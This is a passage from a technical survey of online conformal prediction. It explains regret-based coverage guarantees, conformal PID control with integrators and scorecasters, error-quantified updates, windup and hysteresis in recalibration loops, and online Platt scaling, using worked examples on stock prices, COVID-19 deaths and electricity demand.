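Linearized regret, R(u), is never smaller than ordinary regret, because the pinball loss is convex and so lies above its tangents. If the scores are bounded and R(u) grows more slowly than T for every fixed u, including values far outside the range of the scores, the miss rate converges to its target.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let E be the number of misses beyond 0.1T. The slopes add up to −E, so R(u) equals the sum of g_t q_t plus uE. A threshold of zero would have had a loss of 0.9 times the score, and by convexity g_t q_t is at least minus that amount. For scores of at most 1 and positive u, this gives

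E/T ≤ R(u)/(uT) + 0.9/u.

When u = 90, the last term is 0.01, and the other term vanishes as T grows. The excess miss rate therefore ends up no higher than 1 percentage point, and a larger u lowers that limit. Negative values of u limit a shortage of misses in the same way.

The method with thresholds of 0.48 and 0.98 does not meet this condition. It misses every time, so its linearized regret against u = 1 grows by 0.243 per round even though its ordinary regret is negative. The betting and portfolio methods meet the condition, which bounds their coverage after any number of rounds. The original analysis of the betting method proved only convergence.

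Another way to get coverage from regret is to change the loss. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies methods that receive only partial feedback, and constructs a loss from both misses and set size. Any method whose regret on this loss grows more slowly than T covers at least the target share of outcomes in the long run. Liang and colleagues define regret differently, as the sum of the gaps between instantaneous coverage and its target, so a bound on their regret directly bounds coverage error.

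## Conformal prediction as a PID controller, 2023

A method that chooses its step size automatically can change how strongly it reacts to a miss, but it still reacts only afterwards. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) set the step size by a rule of thumb and added parts to the feedback loop. They took the design from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is standard in engineering.

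A car's cruise control can work as a PID controller. Suppose the driver sets a speed of 100 km/h, and the car reaches a hill that requires 10% more throttle. The proportional part adds throttle in proportion to the current gap in speed, for example 2% for each km/h. On its own, it leaves the car at 95 km/h, because it supplies the extra 10% only while there is a gap of 5 km/h. The integral part adds throttle in proportion to the sum of the gaps over time. The sum keeps growing while the car is too slow, so the throttle keeps opening until the gap closes. The derivative part reacts to how fast the gap is changing, so it adds throttle as soon as the car begins to slow down and reduces it as the car returns to 100 km/h.

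### The parts of the loop

The conformal version adjusts the threshold instead of the throttle, and its error is err_t − α. The next threshold is

q_(t+1) = F_t + η(err_t − α) + r_t(E_t),

where E_t is the surplus of misses so far, the function r_t (the integrator) converts this surplus into a correction, and F_t is a starting value.

If F_t is the previous threshold and the integrator is off, the formula becomes q_(t+1) = q_t + η(err_t − α). This is the familiar threshold correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the quantile tracker, or conformal P control. They usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score, so the method behaves the same whether scores are measured in kilowatts or megawatts. Adding the integrator gives PI control. In full PID control, F_t comes from a scorecaster, a second model that forecasts a quantile of the next score.

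ACI is also a quantile tracker, but it tracks each score's rank among past scores, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, instead of the score itself. The tracked threshold is 1 − α_t. Because these ranks are always bounded, ACI needs no limit on the scores.

The analogy with cruise control is loose. A true proportional controller would compute the threshold from the latest error alone, for example as 9 megawatts plus η(err_t − α). That threshold could take only two values, and if forecast errors always exceeded both, the intervals would never cover the outcome. The quantile tracker instead changes the previous threshold by an amount proportional to the latest error. If it starts at zero, its threshold is always ηE_t, so it already integrates all past errors, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Its coverage guarantee depends on this.

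The third part replaces the derivative term with a scorecaster, which can use the time of day, recent trends or data that the original forecaster never had. A derivative term would use err_t − err_(t−1), which can only be −1, 0 or 1. A scorecaster is useful when the forecaster is too expensive to retrain, or when a health agency collects forecasts from outside groups but has more detailed data of its own.

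### Coverage from saturation

The integrator r_t must saturate, meaning that it adds at least b once the surplus of misses exceeds a limit L(t), and subtracts at least b once the shortage of misses exceeds L(t). The amount b is large enough to cover every possible score. L(t) may grow, but more slowly than t.

To see why this guarantees coverage, suppose the scores lie between −b and b and the threshold consists of the integrator alone. The surplus of misses then never exceeds L(T) + 1 after T rounds. If the surplus is at most L before a round, a miss adds only 1 − α, so the surplus stays below L + 1. If the surplus is above L, the threshold is at least b, so a miss is impossible and the surplus falls by α. The same argument in reverse limits a shortage of misses. The miss rate is therefore within (L(T) + 1)/T of α on every sequence, and this bound goes to zero because L grows more slowly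 than T.

To include the scorecaster, let F be everything in the threshold except the integrator. Subtracting F from both the score and the threshold doesn't change whether the score is below the threshold, so the misses stay the same. If the scores and F lie between −b/2 and b/2, the adjusted scores lie between −b and b, and the same proof applies.

The proof does not require F to be accurate. Suppose forecast errors are at most 10 megawatts, and a broken scorecaster outputs −10 in every round. Here b is 20, so a saturated integrator adds at least 20 megawatts. The threshold is then at least 10, and the set covers every outcome. The long-run miss rate is therefore the same even if a bad scorecaster makes the sets too wide or too erratic.

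In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tangent function as the integrator:

r_t(x) = K tan(x log t/(Ct)),

which becomes infinite when x log t/(Ct) reaches π/2. K sets the scale of the correction and C the point of saturation. For 1,000 rounds and a tolerated coverage error of 5 percentage points, their suggested formula gives C = 0.544. If K is 10 megawatts, a surplus of 20 misses in round 1,000 then adds 2.6 megawatts to the threshold, a surplus of 60 adds 9.5, and a surplus of 120 adds about 207. From a surplus of 124, the set is infinite.

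The tangent has no upper limit, so the theorem holds even for unbounded scores, but the method can then produce infinite sets, as ACI does. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* clips the argument of the tangent to keep the sets finite, which restricts the theorem to bounded scores. The R package *conformalForecast* (2026) extends the controller to forecasts several steps ahead, under similar conditions on the scores and the integrator.

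The guarantee is also weak for realistic numbers of rounds. For the tangent, L(t) is proportional to t/log t, so the bound on the coverage error shrinks only like 1/log T. In the example, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 12.5 points instead of the intended 5, because the formula for C rounds one of its terms up to a whole number. With the same C, the bound after a million rounds is 6.2 points, compared with a bound of 0.018 points for ACI at γ = 0.005. The evidence that the controller keeps coverage close to its target therefore comes from experiments.

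### Share prices, COVID-19 deaths and electricity demand

The first experiment compared ACI with the quantile tracker on the daily opening price of Amazon stock, with a 90% target. It used four forecasters: an autoregressive model, which predicts from the last three prices, two statistical methods called Prophet and Theta, and a Transformer neural network. With large step sizes (0.1 for ACI, half the largest recent score for the tracker), the results were:

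| Forecaster | ACI coverage | ACI median width | Tracker coverage | Tracker median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 90.0% | infinite | 89.8% | 18.6 |
| Prophet | 90.1% | 60.6 | 89.7% | 31.9 |
| Theta | 90.0% | infinite | 89.6% | 18.7 |
| Transformer | 90.2% | 46.0 | 89.7% | 35.5 |

With two of the forecasters, more than half of ACI's sets were infinite, probably because the method treats the two ends of the interval separately. If each end has a target miss rate of 5%, a single miss lowers its level from 0.05 to −0.045, and that end stays infinite for nine rounds. Clipping ACI's sets to the largest score yet observed eliminated the infinite sets, but the median width for the autoregressive model was still 41.8.

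At the default step sizes (0.005 for ACI, a tenth of the largest recent score for the tracker), the difference was much smaller. With the autoregressive model, both methods covered 89.4% of prices, with median widths of 13.4 and 13.3. ACI still produced some infinite sets, and its coverage generally oscillated more. The tracker's advantage is therefore mainly that it tolerates large step sizes better. In a similar test on Google stock, adding the integrator compensated for a tracker step size that was deliberately set too small.

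The most realistic experiment used four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022, with an 80% coverage target. The original intervals came from the ensemble of models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its official communications. In ten weeks of the first winter, the ensemble's intervals missed the number of deaths eight times, while the full PID controller's missed three times. The scorecaster used recent forecast errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most models in the ensemble ignored links between states, but the winter wave reached most states at about the same time, so errors elsewhere helped predict errors in California.

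Over the whole period, however, the ensemble covered 82% of outcomes in California, slightly above its 80% target, and the controller covered 86%. The average interval widened by 37%, from 625 deaths to 858. In New York and Texas, the ensemble covered 78% and 75%, and the controller covered 85% in both, with intervals about 50% wider. The controller prevented a long cluster of misses, but its overall coverage was further from 80% than the ensemble's in California and New York. The experiment compared only the ensemble with the full controller, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scorecaster and how much from feedback.

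For half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, a Transformer forecast a whole day at once and learned from new data only once a day. ACI covered 89.9% of outcomes with a median width of 0.426, on a scale where demand lies between 0 and 1, and at least a tenth of its sets were infinite. The PID controller covered 90.1% with a median width of 0.175 and no very large sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues retrained its scorecaster, a Theta model with a seasonal component, every half hour, so it could predict how errors vary over the day. They caution that such large improvements require an imperfect forecaster.

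### When a scorecaster makes things worse

If the scores contain no pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise. Suppose the signed forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An upper limit 1.28 above the forecast then covers 90% of them. If a scorecaster adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, the adjusted scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, and the limit has to average 1.60 above the forecast to keep the same coverage.

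Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that generic scorecasters are unlikely to be robust enough for high-stakes problems. On Amazon stock with the default step size, adding a Theta scorecaster to PI control reduced coverage from 89.4% to 87.7% and made it less stable. But a scorecaster helped on an artificial sequence of steadily increasing scores, where the tracker alone covered 81.5%, PI control 86.1% and PID control 90.2%. The scorecaster could forecast the trend, while feedback lagged behind it.

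Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, found the same contrast within one dataset. They added a Theta scorecaster to their own feedback method on the New South Wales data. The average width fell from 0.384 to 0.193 with Prophet, a poor forecaster for these data, but rose from 0.117 to 0.420 with the much better autoregressive model. Coverage was 90% to 90.3% in all four cases, so checking coverage alone would have missed the increase in width.

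The other settings matter less. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* tested 343 combinations of step size, K and C with the same forecasts and scorecaster. Each covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes. The recommended combination had an average width of 0.360, and the narrowest had 0.348. A weighted mixture of all 343 reached 0.352. The mixture gives more weight to controllers with narrow intervals and few misses, and penalizes misses more heavily after its own intervals have missed. In three further simulations, its intervals were again about 2% narrower than the recommended controller's, but its worst 500-round stretches had lower coverage.

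These simulations also compared PID control with DtACI, the weighted mixture of ACI copies. On unchanging data, DtACI's intervals were 3% narrower at the same coverage. When the mean drifted gradually, PID control's intervals were 12% narrower, partly because they covered 89.9% of outcomes, compared with 90.6% for DtACI.

### Feedback that uses the size of the error

The quantile tracker makes the same correction whether an outcome lies just outside the interval or far from it. Error-quantified conformal inference (ECI), the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a term that depends on the distance d = s_t − q_t between the score and the threshold:

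q_(t+1) = q_t + η(err_t − α + d × w(d)), where w(d) = e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d))².

The extra term is 0.02 at a distance of 0.1, reaches its maximum of 0.22 near 1.5, and falls to 0.03 at 5. Wu and colleagues wanted it to shrink at large distances so that a single extreme outcome would not distort later sets. With α = 0.1, a miss by 1.5 raises the threshold by 1.12η instead of 0.9η. The effect on covered rounds is proportionally larger, because an outcome 1.5 inside the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.32η instead of 0.1η. ECI therefore mainly helps sets that have become too wide to narrow faster.

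On Amazon stock with the autoregressive model, ECI's average width was 17.1, compared with 19.1 for a tracker with a fixed step size and 59.2 for PID control. On electricity demand, the widths were 0.117, 0.133 and 0.434. All three methods covered 89.5% to 90% of outcomes. ECI's large advantage over PID control comes from leaving out an unsuitable scorecaster, so the comparison with the tracker is more informative. ECI's intervals were 10% to 12% narrower than the tracker's, and part of that improvement may come from its step size, which adapts to the recent range of scores. For every method, Wu and colleagues report the best of several step sizes.

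The extra term weakens the coverage guarantee because the updates no longer add up to the surplus of misses. If the threshold settles, the miss rate ends up at α minus the average of the extra term. The term is negative on covered rounds, so its average can easily be negative, and the miss rate then exceeds the target. The general bound of Wu and colleagues therefore contains a part that does not shrink over time. For scores of up to 10 megawatts, this part alone exceeds 100%. They also prove that no ten consecutive rounds contain more than one miss, but for α = 0.1 this requires a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score. With such a step size, a single miss would widen the interval to at least 18 times what any outcome requires.

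Saturation makes it possible to use the size of the error without losing the guarantee. In *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, Dupuy, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced err_t in the PID controller with a smooth function of the distance. Coverage still converges to its target if they make this change only outside the integrator, which continues to count plain misses. This is because the proof allows any scorecaster, and everything outside the integrator can be treated as one. If the integrator also uses the new feedback, the proof needs an extra condition, which Dupuy and colleagues call potentially quite strong. On Amazon stock, the version with the unchanged integrator gave narrower intervals with the autoregressive model. With the Theta model, the median width fell but the average rose slightly.

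### Learned controllers

Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, replaced the hand-written correction with a neural network that takes the past scores, thresholds and misses and outputs thresholds for eleven confidence levels at once. Its training combines several losses, including the pinball loss and a penalty on wide intervals. Another loss performs much of a feedback controller's function by favouring intervals that cover the next outcome if the recent miss rate is above target, and intervals that miss it otherwise. Without this loss, the average gap between stated and actual coverage on electricity demand rose from 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

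Training cannot guarantee coverage on new data, so Li and Rodríguez add a correction to each of the network's thresholds. The correction follows the tracker's rule but uses the average miss rate over a recent window instead of the latest outcome. The network thus acts as a scorecaster. Their coverage proof sums the corrections, as the ACI proof does, but it assumes that the total stays bounded, whereas the ACI proof has to establish this.

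Predicting all the levels together addresses a problem with separate feedback loops, which can produce intervals that cross. Suppose two ACI loops with γ = 0.1 produce a 90% and an 85% interval, with levels of 0.10 and 0.15, and the outcome falls inside the 90% interval but outside the 85% one. The first level rises to 0.11 and the second falls to 0.065, so the 85% interval becomes wider than the 90% one. The CDC rejects forecasts whose intervals cross. On influenza data, none of the forecasts from a PID controller had properly nested intervals. Li and Rodríguez therefore penalize crossing during training and adjust the network again before each forecast.

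They compared the methods on five datasets after sorting every method's intervals so that they were nested. The table shows the average gap between stated and actual coverage, in percentage points, for forecasts one step ahead:

| Data | Neural controller | PI control | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| Influenza | 10.4 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Weather | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Server sensors | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
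| Electricity demand | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

After sorting, the neural controller had the smallest gap on all five datasets, but before sorting, the PI controller had the smallest gap on most of them. The neural controller's advantage is therefore clearest when a user needs several nested intervals, and the results do not show that it is better for a single 90% interval. Li and Rodríguez also left out the scorecaster, claiming that it breaks the coverage guarantee, but that claim contradicts the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

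ACI scored better than the neural controller on three of the five datasets (influenza, server sensors and electricity demand) under a measure that combines interval width with a penalty for misses. Li and Rodríguez acknowledge that their intervals are sometimes wider than other methods' and that performance can be sensitive to the training settings, which they tuned with 100 rounds of automatic search for each dataset.

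## Windup, slow recovery and hysteresis

ACI and the quantile tracker, like the integrator in a PID controller, keep a running total of surplus misses. Their coverage guarantees depend on this total, but it also makes the current interval depend partly on conditions that no longer hold.

### Fast widening, slow narrowing

Intervals can widen much faster than they can narrow, because it takes nine covered rounds to cancel one miss at a target miss rate of 10%, and 99 at a target of 1%.

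Suppose the town's forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts, and a tracker with a step size of 1 megawatt has settled at the correct threshold of 9. When the factory opens and the errors double, the threshold rises by an average of 0.45 megawatts on the first day, and it reaches 17 of the required 18 megawatts after about 43 days. Suppose the factory then closes once the threshold has reached 18. No error exceeds 10 megawatts any more, so every interval contains the actual value and the threshold falls by exactly 0.1 megawatts a day. It takes 80 days to reach 10, and until then every interval is wider than necessary.

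The tracker narrows slowly because it responds only to whether an error exceeds the threshold, not to the size of the error. If the threshold is 18 megawatts, an error of 2 lowers it by the same amount as an error of 17. ECI, a method from Wu and colleagues, also responds to the size of the error, so it can narrow faster. On Google's share price, with an autoregressive forecaster, the average width was 33.8 for a tracker with a fixed step size and 20.0 for ECI, though ECI's coverage was one percentage point lower. With the Prophet forecaster, the widths were almost equal, at 57.6 and 56.1.

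*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of AI agents' hourly scores. After a new release of Windsurf, a coding agent, ACI's intervals widened by 35% within 6 hours and took 48 hours to return to their earlier width. The result comes from a single release, and part of the delay may reflect real uncertainty while the scores settled.

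### An easy spell and its aftermath

The same memory that keeps intervals too wide can also leave them too narrow. Suppose ACI issues hourly forecasts with γ = 0.005 and a fixed set of calibration errors, spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts. The factory then shuts down for 75 days, and the forecasts become almost exact. Every interval contains the true value, so the miscoverage level rises by 0.0005 an hour. After 1,800 hours, it has risen from 0.1 to 1, and the threshold has fallen from 9 megawatts to almost zero.

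These narrow intervals are right for the shutdown. When the factory reopens and the old errors return, however, nearly every interval misses. The level has to fall by 0.9 to get back to 0.1, which takes 0.9/0.005 = 180 misses beyond the usual 10%. Gibbs and Candès derived a formula for the average behaviour of ACI after a bad starting level, and it gives the following recovery:

| Hours since reopening | Miss probability | Excess misses so far |
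|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 65% | 71 |
| 200 | 43% | 114 |
| 400 | 22% | 156 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 179 |

In the first 200 hours after the reopening, about 134 intervals miss instead of 20. The miss rate since the start of the shutdown is still only 6.7%, because the 1,800 easy hours had no misses. By 1,000 hours after the reopening, it has risen to its target of 10.0%. An engineer who monitors only this long-run average would never see it exceed the target, although 28% of the intervals since the reopening have missed.

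A milder easy spell causes fewer excess misses. If the errors had halved instead of vanishing, the level would have settled near 0.55, and the return would have caused 90 excess misses. Raising the step size to γ = 0.05 would also have cut the original 180 excess misses to 18, but the level would then fluctuate more in stable conditions.

The example is this severe because its calibration set is fixed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) presents ACI with such a set, but Gibbs and Candès used a rolling window of the latest 1,250 scores in their stock experiment. With the same window in this example, the tiny errors of the shutdown gradually replace the old ones. Intervals then start to miss occasionally during the shutdown, which brings the level back to about 0.11 by its end. After the reopening, about 20 intervals in a row miss. By then the level is close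 to zero, and the window contains enough large errors to supply a suitable threshold. The first 200 hours have about 19 excess misses instead of 114, though some intervals are infinite.

Control engineers usually reserve the word windup for a controller whose output has reached a physical limit, such as a fully open valve, while its integrator keeps adding up the remaining error. MathWorks' *Anti-Windup Control Using a PID Controller* shows that when the target then changes, the output takes a long time to return to the range in which the equipment can respond.

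ACI can behave the same way if engineers cap the intervals at 10 megawatts but put no limit on the stored level. If the errors double, so that half of them exceed the cap, the level falls to zero and then, over another 1,000 rounds, to −2. Once the errors return to normal, the level takes 4,000 rounds to climb back to zero, and every interval in that time has the maximum width. Standard ACI avoids this by issuing infinite intervals.

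### Adding an integrator on Google stock

In an experiment on Google's daily opening share price, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether a separate integrator can speed up a slow tracker. They deliberately set the tracker's step size to a hundredth of the largest recent score, a tenth of their usual choice. The target coverage was 90%, and each cell gives the result without and then with the integrator:

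| Forecaster | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 89.5%, 89.6% | 6, 3 | 16.4, 22.8 |
| Prophet | 88.2%, 88.8% | 31, 13 | 91.5, 60.7 |
| Theta | 89.1%, 89.6% | 58, 6 | 44.3, 32.8 |
| Transformer | 81.7%, 89.7% | 106, 10 | 219, 73.8 |

With the Transformer, the slow tracker missed 106 days in a row. The integrator cut the longest run of misses to 10 days and raised coverage by 8 points, while the median width fell by two thirds. The tracker's intervals had therefore been wide at the wrong times. With the autoregressive model, which had few long runs of misses, the integrator mainly widened the intervals.

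With Prophet, coverage began to oscillate more towards the end of the series. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the integrator's memory of the whole series. Late in a long series, overall coverage can be close to 90% even when recent coverage is not. For example, 20 consecutive misses after 200 days raise a 10% miss rate to 18%, but the same run after 2,000 days raises it only to 10.9%.

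Their integrator's formula adds to the effect because it divides the surplus of misses by a quantity that grows almost in proportion to time. With the settings used earlier for the town's forecasts, a surplus of 20 misses adds 2.6 megawatts to the threshold in round 1,000 but only 0.3 in round 10,000. The experiment did not include an integrator with a shorter memory, so it does not test this explanation.

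### When the past does not fade

All these effects are temporary if the loop keeps receiving outcomes. Suppose two copies of ACI receive the same hourly data after the factory reopens, one starting at a level of 1 and the other at 0.1. The average difference between them halves every 138 hours and is below 0.01 after 1,000. This is a lag, whereas hysteresis is a difference that persists under identical conditions. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has hysteresis by design. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last below 19 or above 21.

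A recalibration loop can develop lasting hysteresis if its decisions determine which outcomes it observes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies language models that can decline to answer. The learner receives only feedback on the model's response, not the correct answer, and is meant to limit the share of given answers that are wrong.

The following calculation applies a simple feedback rule, not that paper's algorithm, to such a model. The model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the target is for 10% of its answers to be wrong. Each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.045, and each right answer lowers it by 0.005. The threshold doesn't change when the model declines to answer, because nobody learns whether its answer would have been right.

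Suppose a model's confidence threshold for answering is 0.80 and its confidence never exceeds 0.95. A fault in its document database causes four wrong answers in a row, which raises the threshold to 0.98, so the model stops answering. Engineers repair the database the next day, but the threshold can fall only after a correct answer, so it stays at 0.98 indefinitely. An identical model installed after the repair would still have a threshold of 0.80. The recorded error rate doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that never answers adds no errors.

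Bad luck can have the same effect even when nothing is faulty. If the bar has a lower limit and every answer has at least some fixed chance of being wrong, a long enough run of wrong answers will eventually occur. Such runs also repeatedly drive ACI with a constant step size to extreme coverage, but in ACI the next outcomes bring the coverage back.

Selective evidence can also make a system too confident. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers document retrieval, where a user can identify the right document only if the system has retrieved it. A yes-or-no loop can still work if it counts an absent document as a miss, but the missed document's score remains unknown. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the threshold is 9, and engineers recalibrate using only the scores they can see. The visible scores end at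 9, so the new threshold is their 90% point, 8.1. The next recalibration lowers it to 7.3, and after ten recalibrations the threshold is 3.1 and coverage is 31%. Ge and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of feedback and proved that its regret relative to the best conformal predictor grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

A classifier can avoid lock-in under one-sided feedback, where it sees the correct label only when it answers. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) analyses this setting when ordinary cases, drawn independently from one distribution, are mixed with arbitrary cases chosen by an adversary. For a broad range of classifiers, one setting of the algorithm limits both the number of unanswered ordinary cases and the number of errors beyond those of the best fixed classifier to order T^(2/3) over T cases, up to logarithmic factors.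 The share of ordinary cases left unanswered therefore goes to zero as T grows.

Another remedy is to check at random some outcomes that the system would otherwise not observe. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts ACI to intermittent feedback by dividing each update by the probability of observing that outcome. This probability must stay above zero, and small values make the updates large. With γ = 0.005 and a 5% chance of a check, a single update is as large as it would be with γ = 0.1 and every outcome observed.

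The problem disappears if the system gets its evidence by declining to answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that pass difficult cases to a more resource-intensive process, which reveals the correct label. A higher confidence threshold therefore yields more evidence instead of less.

### Forgetting and resetting

Control engineers have several simple ways to limit windup. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, describes limiting the integrator's output, often to 50–80% of what the equipment can deliver, and freezing or resetting the integrator when the equipment reaches its limit. These methods are harder to apply to conformal prediction. The vehicle's controller uses accumulated error only as a means of reaching its target, but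 a long-run coverage guarantee is about the accumulated error itself, so discarding part of that error can invalidate the guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose an integrator that counts only the misses of the last w rounds. They give no theorem for it, but their proof method yields a weaker guarantee. Suppose the target miss rate is 10%, w = 500, and the integrator forces the set to contain every outcome whenever the recent surplus exceeds 20 misses. The surplus in any 500 rounds then never exceeds 21, so the miss rate in each such window is at most 14.2%. An integrator with unlimited memory has no such guarantee for each window. But with the windowed integrator, the miss rate could stay at 14% forever, because each old surplus leaves the window before the integrator corrects it.

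A weighted average of past errors resembles forgetting but does not remove windup. Wu and colleagues tested a version of ECI in which the weight of each error shrinks by 5% per round. On Google stock, its intervals were on average 0.1% to 7% narrower than those of ordinary ECI, with almost the same coverage. The weights apply to the correction, but the threshold still adds up all corrections, so each error eventually has its full effect, spread over about 20 rounds.

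Resetting ACI's level to 0.1 removes the effect of past errors, and each stretch between resets then has its own guarantee of at most 21 misses too many or 181 too few at γ = 0.005. With four resets in 10,000 rounds, the total is therefore between 95 and 1,105 misses, compared with a target of 1,000. The upper limit is still useful, and the main risk is that intervals are too wide overall. In the shutdown example, an immediate reset would restore 90% coverage as soon as the factory reopened, but only 3.6% of intervals would miss over the whole 2,800 hours.

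Resetting the step size, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in their work on decaying steps, does not change the current level but makes later updates larger. If ten consecutive misses after the reopening raised γ from 0.005 to 0.05, there would be about 26 excess misses instead of 180. But their trigger also responds to 30 consecutive covered rounds, so it would have raised γ during the shutdown too, and the level would have reached 1 much sooner.

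### Recomputing old scores

Part of a loop's memory is in its calibration scores. Most methods compute each score once, using the model available at the time. After the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the large errors the model made while learning the new relation stay in the calibration window and keep the intervals wide. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* instead recomputes every score in the window whenever a new outcome arrives. Each recomputed score measures how badly the current model would have predicted an old outcome if it had not trained on that outcome.

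Refitting the model once for each old outcome would be far too slow, so the method uses linear smoothers. These are models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. For suitable linear smoothers, the error without case i equals the ordinary error divided by 1 − S_i, where S_i is the weight of case i's own outcome in its own prediction. For example, an error of 2 with a weight of 0.2 becomes 2.5. With a window of 250 cases, an update took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for repeated refitting.

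In two simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 rounds and then stayed the same until round 1,000. The table compares the same type of regression model with and without retrospective adjustment, using ACI with γ = 0.005 and a 90% target, averaged over 50 runs:

| Simulation | Coverage without | Width without | Coverage with | Width with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
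| Linear | 95.5% | 4.13 | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Nonlinear | 93.7% | 2.63 | 90.3% | 2.13 |

Without the adjustment, the intervals contained the true value too often because outdated errors kept them wide. Recomputing the errors made the intervals 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the nonlinear one, partly because it removed the excess coverage. ACI's update rule does not change, so its long-run guarantee still holds.

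The simulations favour the method because only the relation changed, while the noise stayed the same. If outcomes become less noisy, refitting cannot remove the extra noise from the old ones, so their errors remain large until they leave the window. The method also requires a suitable type of model, and the computation per update grows with the square of the window length. Long windows gave overly wide intervals, and short ones gave coverage further from the target.

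Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) argue in *AdaptNC* that robotics methods that adjust only the threshold and keep the score function fixed produce prediction regions much larger than necessary when the environment changes.

### Leaving small errors uncorrected

A dead zone is a range of errors that the loop does not correct. It is meant to stop the loop from reacting to chance, and its effect on the guarantee depends on which error the loop ignores.

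The PID controller's integrator can output zero when the accumulated surplus or shortage of misses is small without losing the coverage guarantee, because the proof restricts the integrator only once the imbalance passes a limit. After 10,000 rounds at the correct threshold, the surplus has a standard deviation of 30 misses, so a dead zone of 60 in either direction would filter out most chance variation. If the integrator reaches full strength at 120, the miss rate is still within 1.2 percentage points of its target. Both limits can grow like the square root of time, and the gap between the miss rate and its target will still go to zero.

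But such a dead zone makes windup worse. If an easy period leaves a shortage of 60 misses, the integrator does nothing until there is a surplus of 60, which takes 120 excess misses. If coverage has fallen to 45%, those misses take about 270 rounds to accumulate.

A dead zone, in which the loop ignores near misses, removes the guarantee. If the loop makes no correction when an outcome lies within 0.5 megawatts of the interval's edge, the interval can miss every outcome by 0.4 megawatts and never widen. For an integrator with altered feedback, Dupuy and colleagues also require that, from some round on, the true imbalance in misses never exceeds the imbalance computed from that feedback. A dead zone can violate this condition because near misses count toward the true imbalance but not the computed one.

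Wu and colleagues apply a dead zone only to ECI's extra term and keep the ordinary correction for every miss. In their experiments, the extra term acts only when the distance between score and threshold exceeds the range of recent scores, which cannot happen while the threshold lies within that range. So the method is usually just a tracker whose step size adapts to the recent range. It still produced slightly narrower intervals on average than full ECI on Google stock with all three forecasters, which suggests that much of ECI's advantage over a fixed-step tracker there comes from the adaptive step size.

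A dead zone can also cause lasting hysteresis. Suppose a loop changes its level only when the recent miss rate is below 8% or above 12%. Apart from chance variation, intervals that start too narrow widen until the miss rate falls to 12%, and intervals that start too wide narrow until it rises to 8%. Two identical systems can then keep different miss rates under the same conditions, differing by at most the width of the dead zone.

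## Updating class probabilities and language-model confidence in use, 2023 to 2026

The feedback loops described so far adjust a threshold or a level to produce prediction sets. Recalibrating a model that outputs probabilities requires adjusting the whole curve that maps raw outputs to probabilities, because the error can differ from one output to another. If the X-ray classifier's 0.8 should be 0.6, for example, its 0.3 may be right or too low.

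### Refitting Platt scaling after every outcome

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, describe this curve with the two parameters of Platt scaling and update both after every outcome. Their method converts the model's output f to log-odds, z = log(f/(1 − f)), and reports

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))).

With a = 1 and b = 0, the output stays the same. A value of a between 0 and 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, a positive b raises them all, and a negative a reverses them, which helps if the model's predictions have become the opposite of the truth.

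The update, called the online Newton step, reduces the log loss, which is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. The slope of this loss is (p − y)z with respect to a and p − y with respect to b, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The update divides these slopes by a matrix that starts at 100 and grows with the squares of all slopes so far, then multiplies the result by 10.

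Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for its first patient, so that z = 1.386, and the patient is healthy. The slopes for a and b are 1.109 and 0.8. The first step divides by 101.87, which is 100 plus the sum of the squared slopes. The parameter a falls from 1 to 0.891, and b falls from 0 to −0.079. If the classifier outputs 0.8 again, the recalibrated value is 0.76. If the first patient had had pneumonia, that output would have been recalibrated to 0.81.

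Online Platt scaling adapts more slowly over time, like the conformal methods with decaying steps, because the matrix keeps growing and later outcomes have less effect. If all outputs are near 0.8, a small error in the correction takes about 90 more patients to halve after the method has seen 1,000, and about 370 more after it has seen 5,000.

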